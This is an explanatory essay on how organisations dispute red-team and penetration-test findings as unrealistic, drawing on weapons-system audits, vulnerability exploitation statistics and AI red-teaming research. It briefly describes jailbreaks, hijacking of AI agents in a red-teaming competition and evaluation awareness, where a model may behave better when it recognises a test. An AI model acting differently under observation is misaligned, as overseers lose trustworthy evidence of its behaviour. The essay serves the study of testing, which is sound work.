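# How organisations respond to adversarial test results they dispute as unrealistic

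## What adversarial tests show and what "unrealistic" can mean

In an adversarial test, people or programs attack or provoke a system to find out how it fails. The practice began in the military and spread to computer security, then to artificial intelligence (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). Weapons programmes, election offices, banks, medical device makers and AI developers now face such tests, whether or not they requested them.

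Some of these organisations reject what the testers find. They often call the test unrealistic, saying that no real attacker could do what the testers did or that no real user would ever encounter the failure. Sometimes they are right. But "unrealistic" covers at least five different complaints, and the evidence that would settle one is often useless for another.

### Who orders a test and what the testers get

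The most familiar form of adversarial test is the penetration test, in which testers try to break into a computer system within an agreed scope and time. The system owner, meaning the body answerable for the system, usually pays for it. This might be a weapons programme office, a state election office or an AI developer. A ministry, a regulator or a court can also send in testers, and independent researchers may buy the product and attack it.

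NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the testers and the organisation write rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may touch, which tools they may use and at what hours, and what everyone does if something breaks. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that the rules should also contain an explicit threat model, which states who might attack and with what access, skill, time and aim.

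The testers then alternate between discovery and attack. They collect network addresses, staff names and software versions, compare them with lists of known flaws, try to exploit the promising ones, and use any access they gain to explore further. Many tests stop before a step that would do damage, so the worst consequence in the final report may be inferred.

Much of the later disagreement is about what the testers had when they started. Granted access means credentials, documents, equipment or time that the owner gives testers but an attacker would have to obtain. *Penetration Testing*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, distinguishes three degrees of disclosure. In a black-box test, the tester is told only the identity of the target. In a white-box test, the tester has the documentation, network diagrams and source code. A grey-box test is between the two, and the tester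 might start with an ordinary user's account.

Owners give testers extra help for two reasons. They want to know what a disloyal employee, who already has a password, could do. Also, a team with three weeks cannot imitate an intruder with a year to spend, so the owner provides some of what the intruder could have obtained in that time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, applies this reasoning to the most capable attackers. It recommends that red teams standing in for them get insider credentials, physical entry to the buildings, full knowledge of the system, and the kind of network access that an undisclosed software flaw would yield.

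NIST acknowledges in the handbook that this generosity has a drawback. It advises people who will test from both outside and inside to do the outside test first, because knowledge of the internal network is "an advantage that would reduce the validity of the test".

A red team is a group of people who play the attacker. In computer security, the term implies emulating adversaries, which Sinha and colleagues call the defining feature of the work. For AI models, the term now also covers people who try to draw out harmful behaviour of any kind. They typically find jailbreaks, which are inputs or procedures that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, describes the main aim of AI red teaming as coverage, meaning a view of the whole range of harm a model could do.

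Imitating real attacks and covering every possible failure are conflicting goals. A tester who wants coverage looks for every failure, including ones that criminals would have no good reason to exploit, so the test can be sound even if it looks nothing like a crime. The problem arises when somebody reads the result as a forecast of real attacks. Even official definitions are inconsistent on this point. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* collects seven definitions; in one, the testers mimic real-world attacks, and in another, they use all available documentation, including source code.

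NIST expects the testers' final report to describe the flaws, rate the risk and recommend repairs. An internal version should also set out the method and a plan of action with milestones. The owner is then responsible for remediation, which means repairing a flaw or reducing what it can do. Sinha and colleagues describe a custom in computer security that requires the red team to demonstrate the flaw and argue fairly for the risk it poses, and the host to work with the team on a remedy. The owner's engineers can repeat a demonstration, but a risk rating is partly an opinion about the world outside the test, so the owner can dispute it without disputing anything the testers did.

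### Four questions in one finding

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses a standard definition of risk. Risk is a function of threat (what attackers intend and are capable of), vulnerability (the weaknesses of the system) and consequence (how much damage follows and whether anyone can undo it). Intent and capability deserve separate treatment, which makes four questions:

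1. Does the flaw exist?
2. Could a real attacker use it?
3. How likely is it that one will?
4. How bad would that be?

Whether a flaw exists is usually the easiest question to settle. Automated scanners sometimes report flaws that are not there, and NIST recommends checking their output, preferably by hand, but a successful attack shows that the flaw is real. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that more than 400 participants in a public competition made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents and beat each of the 13 models at least once. All 13 therefore have the weakness, but this does not establish how often a criminal would succeed against any of them or what the criminal would gain.

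Suppose a hospital keeps its strong painkillers in electronic cabinets. A nurse types a code, a drawer opens, and the cabinet records who took what. The hospital hires two testers, lends them a spare cabinet and a service technician's login, and gives them two weeks. They report that anyone with the technician's login can open every drawer without leaving a record. The hospital's engineers confirm this in an afternoon. The head of pharmacy still refuses to pay for new software, saying that thieves do not have technicians' logins. The testers reply that the flaw is real, which she never denied, and the meeting ends without agreement.

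Her objection concerns use by a real attacker, which depends on facts outside the test, such as how many technicians share the login, whether it ever changes, and whether people who left the company last year still know it. Likelihood needs separate evidence, since twelve people may know the login without any of them being a thief. Severity depends on how much a drawer holds and what happens to a patient whose dose has gone missing, and she probably knows more about both than two computer specialists do.

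### Five objections under one word

The pharmacist's complaint is that the testers had access no attacker would have. Some Pentagon programme officials said the same about tests of their weapons, and the complaint was central to the dispute over Georgia's voting machines. It makes sense only relative to a threat model. GAO reports that the US Department of Defense distinguishes between insiders, who are authorised users with physical access to the system; near-siders, who have physical access without authorisation, such as a visitor touring a warship; and remote users, who have neither. Needing a staff password to exploit a flaw is a serious obstacle for a remote user but not for an insider. An owner who says no attacker would have such access is usually picturing one particular attacker, and it helps to ask which.

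A second complaint is about effort. The owner accepts that an attacker could get in but argues that the attack takes too much skill, time or money, or that it does not scale. Evaluators can score the time, skill, knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack needs, a measure called attack potential. The Department of Defense similarly sorts attackers into four tiers, from "nascent", with little or no organised capability, to "advanced", with the means for long and complex operations.

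One score can combine the effort of developing an attack with the effort of repeating it. The testers needed two weeks to work out how to open the first cabinet. If a page of instructions then lets anybody with the login open the next one in a minute, that work only has to be done once, and someone else may already have done it. An owner who is right that an attack is hard to develop may therefore be wrong to infer that it is hard to repeat. Attacks also differ in scale. A thief who must stand in front of each cabinet can rob one ward a night, whereas a flaw that works over the hospital network exposes every cabinet at once.

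The third complaint is that the test left out defences that exist in real use. Such a defence, called a compensating control, is a procedure or device outside the flawed component that is meant to stop anyone from exploiting the flaw. The hospital's real cabinets stand in a locked room under a camera, and a pharmacist counts the stock every evening. The testers worked on a spare cabinet in an office, without any of these controls.

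Tests of AI models often omit safeguards deliberately. A developer may deploy a model with a classifier, a separate program that screens inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. In a safeguards-off test, the testers disable some of the deployed protections to measure what the model itself can or will do. A developer who objects that the public product would have blocked the request may be right about the product, but that does not show that the measurement is wrong.

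This is partly why Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to test whole systems. Engineers can build a secure system out of insecure parts if the controls around them are good, but parts that are each safe can also combine into a vulnerable system. The missing-defences objection is therefore a claim about the controls, and somebody has to test those too. If the hospital does its evening count only when the ward is quiet, the objection has to rely on the locked room and the camera alone.

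The next complaint is that the system behaves differently in a staged test. This is hardly an issue for a cabinet, but it is an old problem when people are involved. The NIST handbook lists "lack of realism" among the difficulties of testing because administrators tighten their settings before an announced test and loosen them again afterwards. This makes the owner's system look more secure than it usually is, so the handbook recommends testing without warning.

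Testing AI models is harder because the model itself may react to the test. Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, whether the model states this or researchers infer it. Such a model might behave better than it would in use, or it might do something shocking because the scenario reads like a story that calls for it. Developers can therefore use this objection to dispute an alarming result, and their critics can use it to dispute a reassuring one. Unlike the other objections, it can also call into question whether the flaw exists. The pharmacist never had to deny that the drawer opened, but if a model misbehaves only in tests, the flaw may not exist in the sense that matters to users.

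The last complaint is that the attack adds nothing to what is already possible. The owner can concede that the flaw exists and that attackers can and even will use it, but argue that this causes no additional harm. The dispute is about counterfactual uplift, which is what an attacker gains from a system beyond what other available tools already give. Sinha and colleagues report a standing criticism that research on jailbreaks often ignores whether a web search would turn up the same content. The argument also came up in the dispute over the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI developer Anthropic.

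This argument is good when the comparison is fair, which takes some care to judge. Suppose the hospital's technicians also carry a metal key that opens every drawer. The head of pharmacy can then say that the login trick gives a dishonest technician nothing new. But if the cabinet records the use of the key and not the trick, the trick lets the technician steal without being traced, which the key never did. Whether the uplift is zero depends on whether we compare ways of opening the drawer or ways of opening it unnoticed.

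### What the owner has to decide

A disputed finding matters because someone has to decide whether to act on it. Before a system is in use, its owner can release it, hold it back, or restrict it to certain users or functions. Once it is in use, the owner can restrict or withdraw it. The owner also has to choose whether to repair the flaw now, repair it later or accept the risk. Risk acceptance, in the strict sense, is a recorded decision by a responsible person to leave a known flaw unrepaired. In US weapons programmes, according to GAO, an authorising official has to find the level of cyber risk acceptable before a system may enter operation. An owner who calls a test unrealistic and files the report away also leaves the flaw in place, but without anyone recording a decision to accept the risk.

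The hospital could combine these options by limiting the technician's login to two named people tonight, ordering the software change for the spring, and accepting in writing whatever risk remains until then.

Realism matters more when the remedy is harder to carry out. If a repair takes an hour, the flaw's existence is reason enough to make it, and debating which attackers are plausible takes more effort than the repair. When the remedy means recalling equipment or delaying a release, the decision has to rest on likelihood and severity, and the objections above deserve a proper answer. NIST leans towards repair, advising owners to mitigate any vulnerability that a penetration test discovers, but also to weigh possible remedies against operational needs.

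Many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues point out, so the owner may only be able to add layers of defence, restrict use or accept the risk. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, no later remedy reaches the copies already in circulation, so the argument about whether a test was realistic has to happen before release.

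## The case for discounting results from unrealistic tests

People who discount unrealistic test results usually argue that resources for repairs are limited. An engineer who spends a month fixing a flaw that no attacker would find cannot spend that month on one that attackers already use. Versions of this argument appear in Pentagon officials' complaints about their testers, in the finding by MITRE, a US research non-profit, that proposed attacks on Georgia's voting machines were operationally infeasible, and in AI developers' comments on the conditions in which their models were tested.

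Holders of this view assume that every system has flaws and that a tester with enough access and time will find one, so they learn little from a successful attack under generous conditions. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, security researchers from universities and companies, make an economic version of this argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). Any attack will work if the attacker has enough resources, so a defence can only increase the resources needed. Real attackers choose the method that requires the least to reach their goal, so defenders should deal with the likeliest attacks first. A test that ignores what an attack requires can lead defenders to prioritise unlikely attacks.

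The number of software flaws to prioritise for repair grew very fast in 2026. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, counts 4,275 newly published flaws in January and 17,004 in October. A large jump coincided with Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company says can find flaws by itself. That month, NIST stopped trying to add severity scores and product details to every flaw in its national database.

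Sorting flaws by severity still leaves too many to fix. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that a policy of repairing everything rated 7 or higher on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual ten-point scale, would cover more than half of all published flaws. The company has an interest in saying so, since it helped build an alternative, but that many repairs is a real problem for anyone with a fixed number of engineers.

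### How many known flaws attackers use

Most publicly known software flaws have an identifier in a list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives researchers a total for calculating the share that attackers have used. It is harder to find out which flaws those are.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for entry: the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that somebody ran malicious code against it without the system owner's permission, and there is a clear remedy. Failed attempts count, including attacks on decoy machines, but scanning for the flaw and researchers' demonstrations do not. Under the directive *BOD 22-01*, federal civilian agencies must repair every flaw in the catalogue,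 so they are already required to prioritise flaws by observed use.

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) describes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) as a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. It uses the flaw's description, its age and reports of attacker activity, and its scores change daily. Empirical Security released the fifth version in June 2026, covering more than 318,000 flaws. The company measured how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. The new version scored 0.633 and the previous one 0.514, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

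Several organisations publish counts that can be used to calculate a base rate. GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, a page on a European vulnerability database, compares CISA's catalogue with four others. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation*, a product announcement, gives a total from the company's own monitoring.

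| Source of the count | Exploited flaws | Share of published flaws |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue, September 2026 (GCVE) | 1,726 | about 0.5% |
| All five catalogues combined (GCVE) | 3,135 | about 1% |
| New evidence in the first half of 2026 (VulnCheck) | 495 | 1.4% of that half-year's new flaws |
| EPSS press release (Empirical Security) | not given | about 2.5% ("1 in 40") |
| Company monitoring (Empirical Security) | over 18,000 | 5 to 6% |

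The shares in the first, second and last rows come from dividing by the 318,000 flaws that EPSS covered in June, so they are approximate. The highest estimate is roughly ten times the lowest, and two of the estimates come from the same company. Mertens (2026) also puts the share at 5 to 7% in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, while *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) quotes an earlier figure of 2%.

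Much of the spread comes from what each organisation counts and where it looks. CISA's conditions exclude any flaw without a clear remedy, however often attackers use it. Of the 3,135 flaws in the combined catalogues, 58% are listed only because of reports, with no first-hand observation from a decoy machine or an investigated break-in. Empirical Security concedes that "no observed activity" in its data means only that the company did not see any. All these numbers are therefore closer to minimums than to true rates.

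VulnCheck's figure fell from 1.9% a year earlier because the number of published flaws grew faster than the number exploited. Attackers probably did not slow down. Epoch AI counted about 23,600 published flaws in the first half of 2025 and about 34,900 in the first half of 2026, so 1.9% of the earlier total is roughly 450 flaws, fewer than the 495 in 2026.

The owners' general point holds despite these uncertainties. Even on the highest estimate, more than nine in ten known flaws show no sign of use. Most of the flaws that are exploited reach few organisations. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of them never turned up in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than one in ten. An owner who knows only that a flaw is on the public list should expect that nobody will use it against her this year.

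Few of the flaws that AI tools find are also known to have been exploited so far. VulnCheck attributes 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and has confirmed that 14 of them, or 1.3%, were exploited. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for hardening software with Claude Mythos Preview. Only 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the findings are not public and the public ones are new. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives VulnCheck's median time from publication to known exploitation as 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

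Waiting for evidence of use is also risky, because an owner who repairs only the flaws attackers have already used starts after the attackers do. In the same data, 23% of the newly exploited flaws showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication.

Forecasts fill this gap only partly. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) looked back at flaws that had entered CISA's catalogue and found that fewer than 20% had scored above 0.5 on EPSS before they were added. That is a somewhat harsh test of a 30-day forecast, because a flaw with a steady 10% chance of exploitation each month would correctly score 0.1 throughout the year and still have a 72% chance of being exploited in that time. The study also predates the fifth version of EPSS. But an owner who reads a low monthly score as "never" will often be wrong, and GCVE finds 227 catalogued flaws that EPSS currently scores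 below 0.01.

### Claims that no observation can refute

A logical argument complements the budget argument. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016), a researcher at Microsoft, argues that a successful attack shows that something is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a later attack may defeat it.

Herley argues that no observation can refute a claim of the form "without measure X, you are not secure". Refuting it would require a system that lacks X and will avoid a bad outcome, and nobody can observe that a system will avoid one. Herley mentions that he has used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Anyone who thinks such passwords are unsafe can reply that his luck has not run out yet, and could give the same reply after another fifteen years without incident.

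Softening the claim to "X improves security" helps less than one might expect. Even if people who adopt the measure fare no better than people who do not, its defenders can say that it is a second line of defence that was not needed, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the sample.

New evidence can therefore add a measure to the list but never remove one, which Herley calls a ratchet. His main example is password advice. Someone with 100 accounts and fairly strong passwords who follows the rule of using a separate password for each account has to remember as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Because no observable result supports the individual rules, there is no principled way to choose which to drop.

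This is a good argument against open-ended demands for protection, but it is much weaker against a demonstrated attack. As Herley makes clear, a successful attack refutes the claim that a particular protection is sufficient. In the hospital with the electronic painkiller cabinets, the testers needed only one drawer to refute the belief that the cabinet records every opening.

Herley's argument applies to what testers tend to say next, such as "You must replace the software", which is a claim of necessity, or "A thief will use this sooner or later", which can't be proved wrong because it sets no deadline. Herley criticises "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" as a condition so vague that nobody can ever show it was met. He proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For instance, the testers could make the falsifiable prediction that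 hospitals whose technicians share a login will lose more drugs in a year than hospitals whose technicians do not.

By this standard, the pharmacist's reply that thieves do not have technicians' logins is better formed than an open-ended warning, because a single theft would refute it. But that theft would be the very loss the hospital wanted to prevent. Herley also assumes that we recognise a bad outcome when it happens, whereas a theft by this route leaves no record. The evening count might show that drugs were missing, but not how they were taken.

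### Realistic attackers in machine learning research

Machine learning researchers have had the same dispute about their own experiments. Much of it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. In the 2010s, researchers found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. Many papers on defences followed, often with security as their stated purpose.

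Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, called most studies of adversarial examples "toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. They asked researchers to state an explicit threat model, including which inputs the attacker can supply and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. They also doubted that real attackers need their changes to be invisible. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a film of a television screen, so a defence against invisible changes would not stop him.

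Gilmer and colleagues wanted at least one convincing example for each set of assumptions. They preferred situations drawn from real life but allowed hypothetical future threats, and they did not require proof that an attack had already happened. They applied this rule to their own example, an attack on a home voice assistant through innocent-sounding audio, and admitted that the example holds only if the device does not confirm the command aloud and somebody is in the room who might otherwise become suspicious.

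Four years later, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence that real attackers use gradients, as many laboratory attacks do. Gradients show how a small change to each part of an input would shift the model's output, so an attacker can pick the most effective change instead of guessing. The team searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples. A security company then gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its deep-learning detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and when the team examined a few of the others, it found tricks that had been known for decades.

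A review of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences found that only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually measured an attack by the number of queries it sent to the model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first.

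The evidence for the owners' case may leave out the best attacks. The sample contains pages that left the detector uncertain, and a page that fooled it completely would not have done so. Incident databases likewise contain only what somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues were careful about this, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

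Later work has repeated the claim more often than it has retested it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers systems that detect network intrusions, argues that outsiders can neither see such a model's gradients nor query it freely, and that the drawbacks of most defences against these attacks therefore outweigh their benefits. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real cases. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not use gradients, but argues that they could try random changes and keep whichever works best. On this view, gradients only speed up the search for a weakness that a patient attacker could find without them. The assumption that outsiders lack access is reasonable for an intrusion detector inside a company's network, but anyone who downloads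 a published model can compute its gradients.

### Ranking needs an estimate

The case for discounting is an argument for ranking findings by likelihood, with some allowance for severity, and it works when there is an estimate of likelihood to rank them by. The base rates above are averages for publicly listed flaws, and a disputed test result is often both unlisted and atypical. A login that twelve technicians share has no CVE identifier, so it will never appear in CISA's catalogue or receive an EPSS score. The same is true of most AI model failures. An owner who discounts such a finding because attacks are rare is relying on a rate measured for a different population of flaws.

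She still has to make a rough estimate herself, for example from staff turnover and past losses, and may find that the flaw belongs near the bottom of her list. Of the exploited flaws that *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* examined, 275 (22.4%) had no EPSS score before the exploitation became known. An organisation that treated a missing score as a low one would have left those flaws until last.

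## The case for acting on a result despite the objection

The owners' objection depends on an estimate of how likely an attack is, and testers distrust that estimate. Owners have to guess what an unknown attacker knows and wants, while their own engineers can reproduce the flaw. If the owners guess wrong, an attacker may find out before they do. Testers would therefore repair or restrict whatever they broke before arguing about whether the attack was plausible.

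Those who favour acting on disputed results draw their best evidence from the US military. GAO's 2018 audit of weapon systems describes the tests, programme officials' objections to them and the testers' replies.

### What the Pentagon's test teams did

The auditors read reports of cybersecurity tests on selected weapons from 2012 to 2017. They also interviewed the military test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and officials from nine programme offices. Operational tests take place late in development and inform the decision to put a weapon into service. Nearly all the major programmes that had an operational test in those years had mission-critical flaws, which could stop the weapon from doing its job.

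A test team tried to break in and extend its access, and checked whether the operators noticed and recovered. If the operators didn't notice, the team told them about the attack so it could still assess their response.

In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams looked up default passwords on the internet, because nobody had changed them when installing commercial software. On one system, an ordinary user could read an administrator's name and password in unencrypted internal messages. Some systems partly shut down when a team only scanned them, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons after a scan.

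Once inside, one team could watch the operators' screens in real time. Another displayed a message telling operators to insert two quarters to continue. Operators often missed the intruders. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed although it was deliberately "noisy". When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the team, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red.

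As a test official told GAO, times like the nine seconds taken to guess one password are a poor measure of security, because an adversary with months to work does not care whether guessing a password takes hours or days. GAO also withheld the names of the weapons, chose the nine offices by judgement rather than at random, and warned that some flaws might be gone by the time a weapon entered service. The audit is good evidence that serious flaws were common in weapons under development, but it contains no estimate of how often an enemy would exploit them. The base rates for published software flaws don't provide one either.

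### The objection and the reply

Officials from one programme told GAO that the testers had more information and access than an adversary would. Officials from another said that the testers had asked for details of the system's design, and they considered a test unrealistic if the team relied on the programme office to point out the problem areas.

The test organisations and the NSA dismissed both complaints. They said that adversaries do not work under a test team's limits on time and money, and that teams receive the extra information and access to simulate a moderate to advanced threat more closely. On the Pentagon's scale, a moderate attacker can use customised malware and reach some isolated networks, while an advanced one may build detailed knowledge of its target during a long operation.

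The test teams worked under considerable limits. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and outside events cut one so short that the team had only 41 hours with the system. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which was off limits to the testers. One team could not use classified networks, and another, which worked in a laboratory, had to simulate the weapon's outside communications. The tests generally left out industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines, and none covered counterfeit parts. The teams also looked for the easiest way in rather than every flaw.

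In all these respects, the weapon faced easier conditions in the tests than it would against an enemy. An official who wants to discount a result because the team had the design documents should also consider what the team would have found with another six months.

Many officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity test. Officials from one agency had no test results to support their confidence and offered a list of security controls instead. Test teams routinely defeated poorly set up controls.

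### When access is a fair substitute for time

The testers' reply is sound when the attacker in the threat model could have obtained the same information given more time than the testers had. An intruder can assemble a list of software versions over several months, so giving that list to a team with two weeks only speeds up the test. A weapons programme must expect hostile states to study its designs, so it is reasonable to share design documents with the testers.

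The substitution is unfair when testers receive what a defence is supposed to protect. For example, the testers of the hospital's painkiller cabinets borrowed a technician's login, so they learned nothing about how hard it is for a thief to get one.

A team that receives the documents on the first morning also avoids the risk of discovery, whereas an adversary who spends months learning about a system may make a mistake and get caught. This difference matters a good deal if somebody watches the system closely, but little for a weapon whose operators overlooked a noisy intruder. Nor does a team that takes control in a day with the owner's help show that an enemy would need only a day.

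The test organisations justified the access by citing moderate and advanced attackers, but the test reports describe tools and techniques at the nascent to moderate level. Some teams may therefore have combined a strong attacker's knowledge with a weak attacker's methods. The objection does not apply to some of their findings, such as default passwords, which anyone can look up. But GAO's audit does not sort the findings by the access they required, so readers cannot calculate how many the teams would have made with no access at the start.

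One test assessed a weapon separately against remote users, insiders and near-siders, such as visitors touring a ship. The weapon kept out remote users satisfactorily but failed against the other two groups. The programme office could call that result unrealistic only by arguing that no disloyal employee or curious visitor will ever get near the weapon.

### An enemy who knows the design

Cryptographers have long had an answer to the complaint that testers asked about the design. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key had to stay secret, and its users had to be able to change it at will. An army can issue a new key much faster than it can replace a machine that every regiment already carries.

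Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the same assumption in his 1949 mathematical analysis of secrecy, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which supposes that the enemy knows the system in use. He expected readers to object that this was unrealistic, and replied that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe. He added that it is realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to eventually discover the system.

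This is a good reply to the officials who complained about questions on the design, but a weaker one to those who complained about access, because a password is more like a key than a design. But a key is useful only if its owner can keep it secret and change it. A login that twelve hospital technicians share and nobody changes is in practice part of the design, and so is a default password the manufacturer published.

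The principle is also a rule for designers, not a description of attackers. A programme office could well be right that keeping a weapon's design secret would add months to an enemy's work. But it should not rely on secrecy alone, because it cannot know when those months will end and cannot make the design secret again after a leak.

### What a failed attack is worth

Testers often say that a successful attack proves a flaw exists, while a failed one proves little because the team may have run out of time. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly states that red teaming can prove an AI model has a weakness but cannot give concrete assurance that the model is safe.

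An apparently successful attack still needs to be checked. *GreyZone* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, notes that an agent may claim to have disclosed private information without having done so. Somebody has to confirm that the information reached an unauthorised recipient. Similarly, a run that timed out does not show that the agent resisted the attack.

Researchers who build defences think this standard treats them unfairly. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack paper needs only one success, perhaps against one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence must work across many models and against attackers who adapt. For instance, some attacks that reconstruct private training data work best when the model trains on a single example at a time. These attacks are real, but their importance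 depends on how often people train models that way.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how unequal the two outcomes are. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers either at some suspected rate *p* or at half that rate, and testers want to know which. They try *n* prompts and see no harmful answer. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

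((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^*n*

Testers multiply their prior odds that the model has the higher rate by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 would leave their opinion unchanged. The table converts Kaur's results for 520 prompts, the size of the widely used test set AdvBench, from bits into these ratios.

| Suspected rate of harm | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | × 0.07 | × 0.15 |
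| 1 in 200 | × 0.27 | × 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | × 0.77 | × 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | × 0.97 | × 1.95 |

For rare harms, the testers are right. When the suspected rate is 1 in 10,000, a clean run hardly changes the odds, but a single failure nearly doubles them. Reducing the odds tenfold would take about 46,000 clean prompts, compared with 458 at a suspected rate of 1 in 100.

For common harms, a clean run is strong evidence of safety. Kaur finds that for failure rates above roughly 1.3 in 1,000, a clean run of 520 prompts carries more evidence than a single failure. Owners should be careful with this result, because at 1 in 100 a single failure is also reassuring. A model with that rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure suggests a lower rate. The finding does not justify using a clean run to dismiss a demonstrated failure.

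These calculations concern how often a model fails. The difference in evidential weight between a failure and a clean run is much greater when the question is whether anybody can make the model fail at all. If a test method produces a false alarm once in 100 attempts, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that somebody can by 100, while a clean run barely changes them, however many prompts it contains.

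A failed attack can be stronger evidence that a model is acceptable when the testers are skilled. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because the tester learns from each attempt before making the next. Measuring these rates requires testing the team on a model with a known weakness, and Kaur reports that laboratories almost never publish the results.

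Kaur's reasoning also supports the owners. Suppose a team with generous access breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of acceptable ones. Breaking a system then multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by only 1.06. Likewise, a test that nearly every weapon fails may do little to distinguish a badly protected weapon from an average one. The test is still useful for repairs, because the team can show engineers exactly which password or message let it in.

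Clean results can be unrealistic too. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another popular test set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. An owner who rejects a failure because no real user would type such a prompt should not advertise a clean run on the same prompts as evidence about real users.

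### Known flaws that stayed open

The Pentagon's test teams sometimes broke into weapons through flaws that earlier teams had reported. On one weapon, the programme had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws from a previous assessment, and the new team used uncorrected ones to take control. Officials told GAO that they had identified a solution but contractor error had kept it from being put in place. Another team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

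GAO does not say that the programmes ignored the flaws because they thought the tests were unrealistic. It also does not identify the weapons, so outsiders cannot check whether the officials who disputed the tests were the ones who left flaws open. Other causes are plausible. One programme was supposed to install software updates within 21 days of release, but fully testing an update could take months, and a bad update to an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Some weapons in service can receive updates only when they return to particular locations.

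The record weakens a common defence of delay, that the owner has accepted the finding and will deal with it in due course. Officials did not dispute the finding of the 20 flaws, but 19 were still there when the next team arrived.

### The Pentagon's test office since 2025

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests and reports to Congress on how weapons perform. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is more recent but uses a different measure, whether systems could survive the threats they would face. Of the 12 systems it assessed, DOT&E rated six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities.

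Six of the 12 systems earned the top rating, compared with 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. The increase could be chance, because at an unchanged rate of 30%, six or more of 12 systems would earn the top rating about one year in eight. The ratings also cover physical attack and electronic warfare, so they do not measure cybersecurity alone.

Testers also still face restrictions. DOT&E judged testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, and the limitations it lists include networks and subsystems that were off limits to cyber testers.

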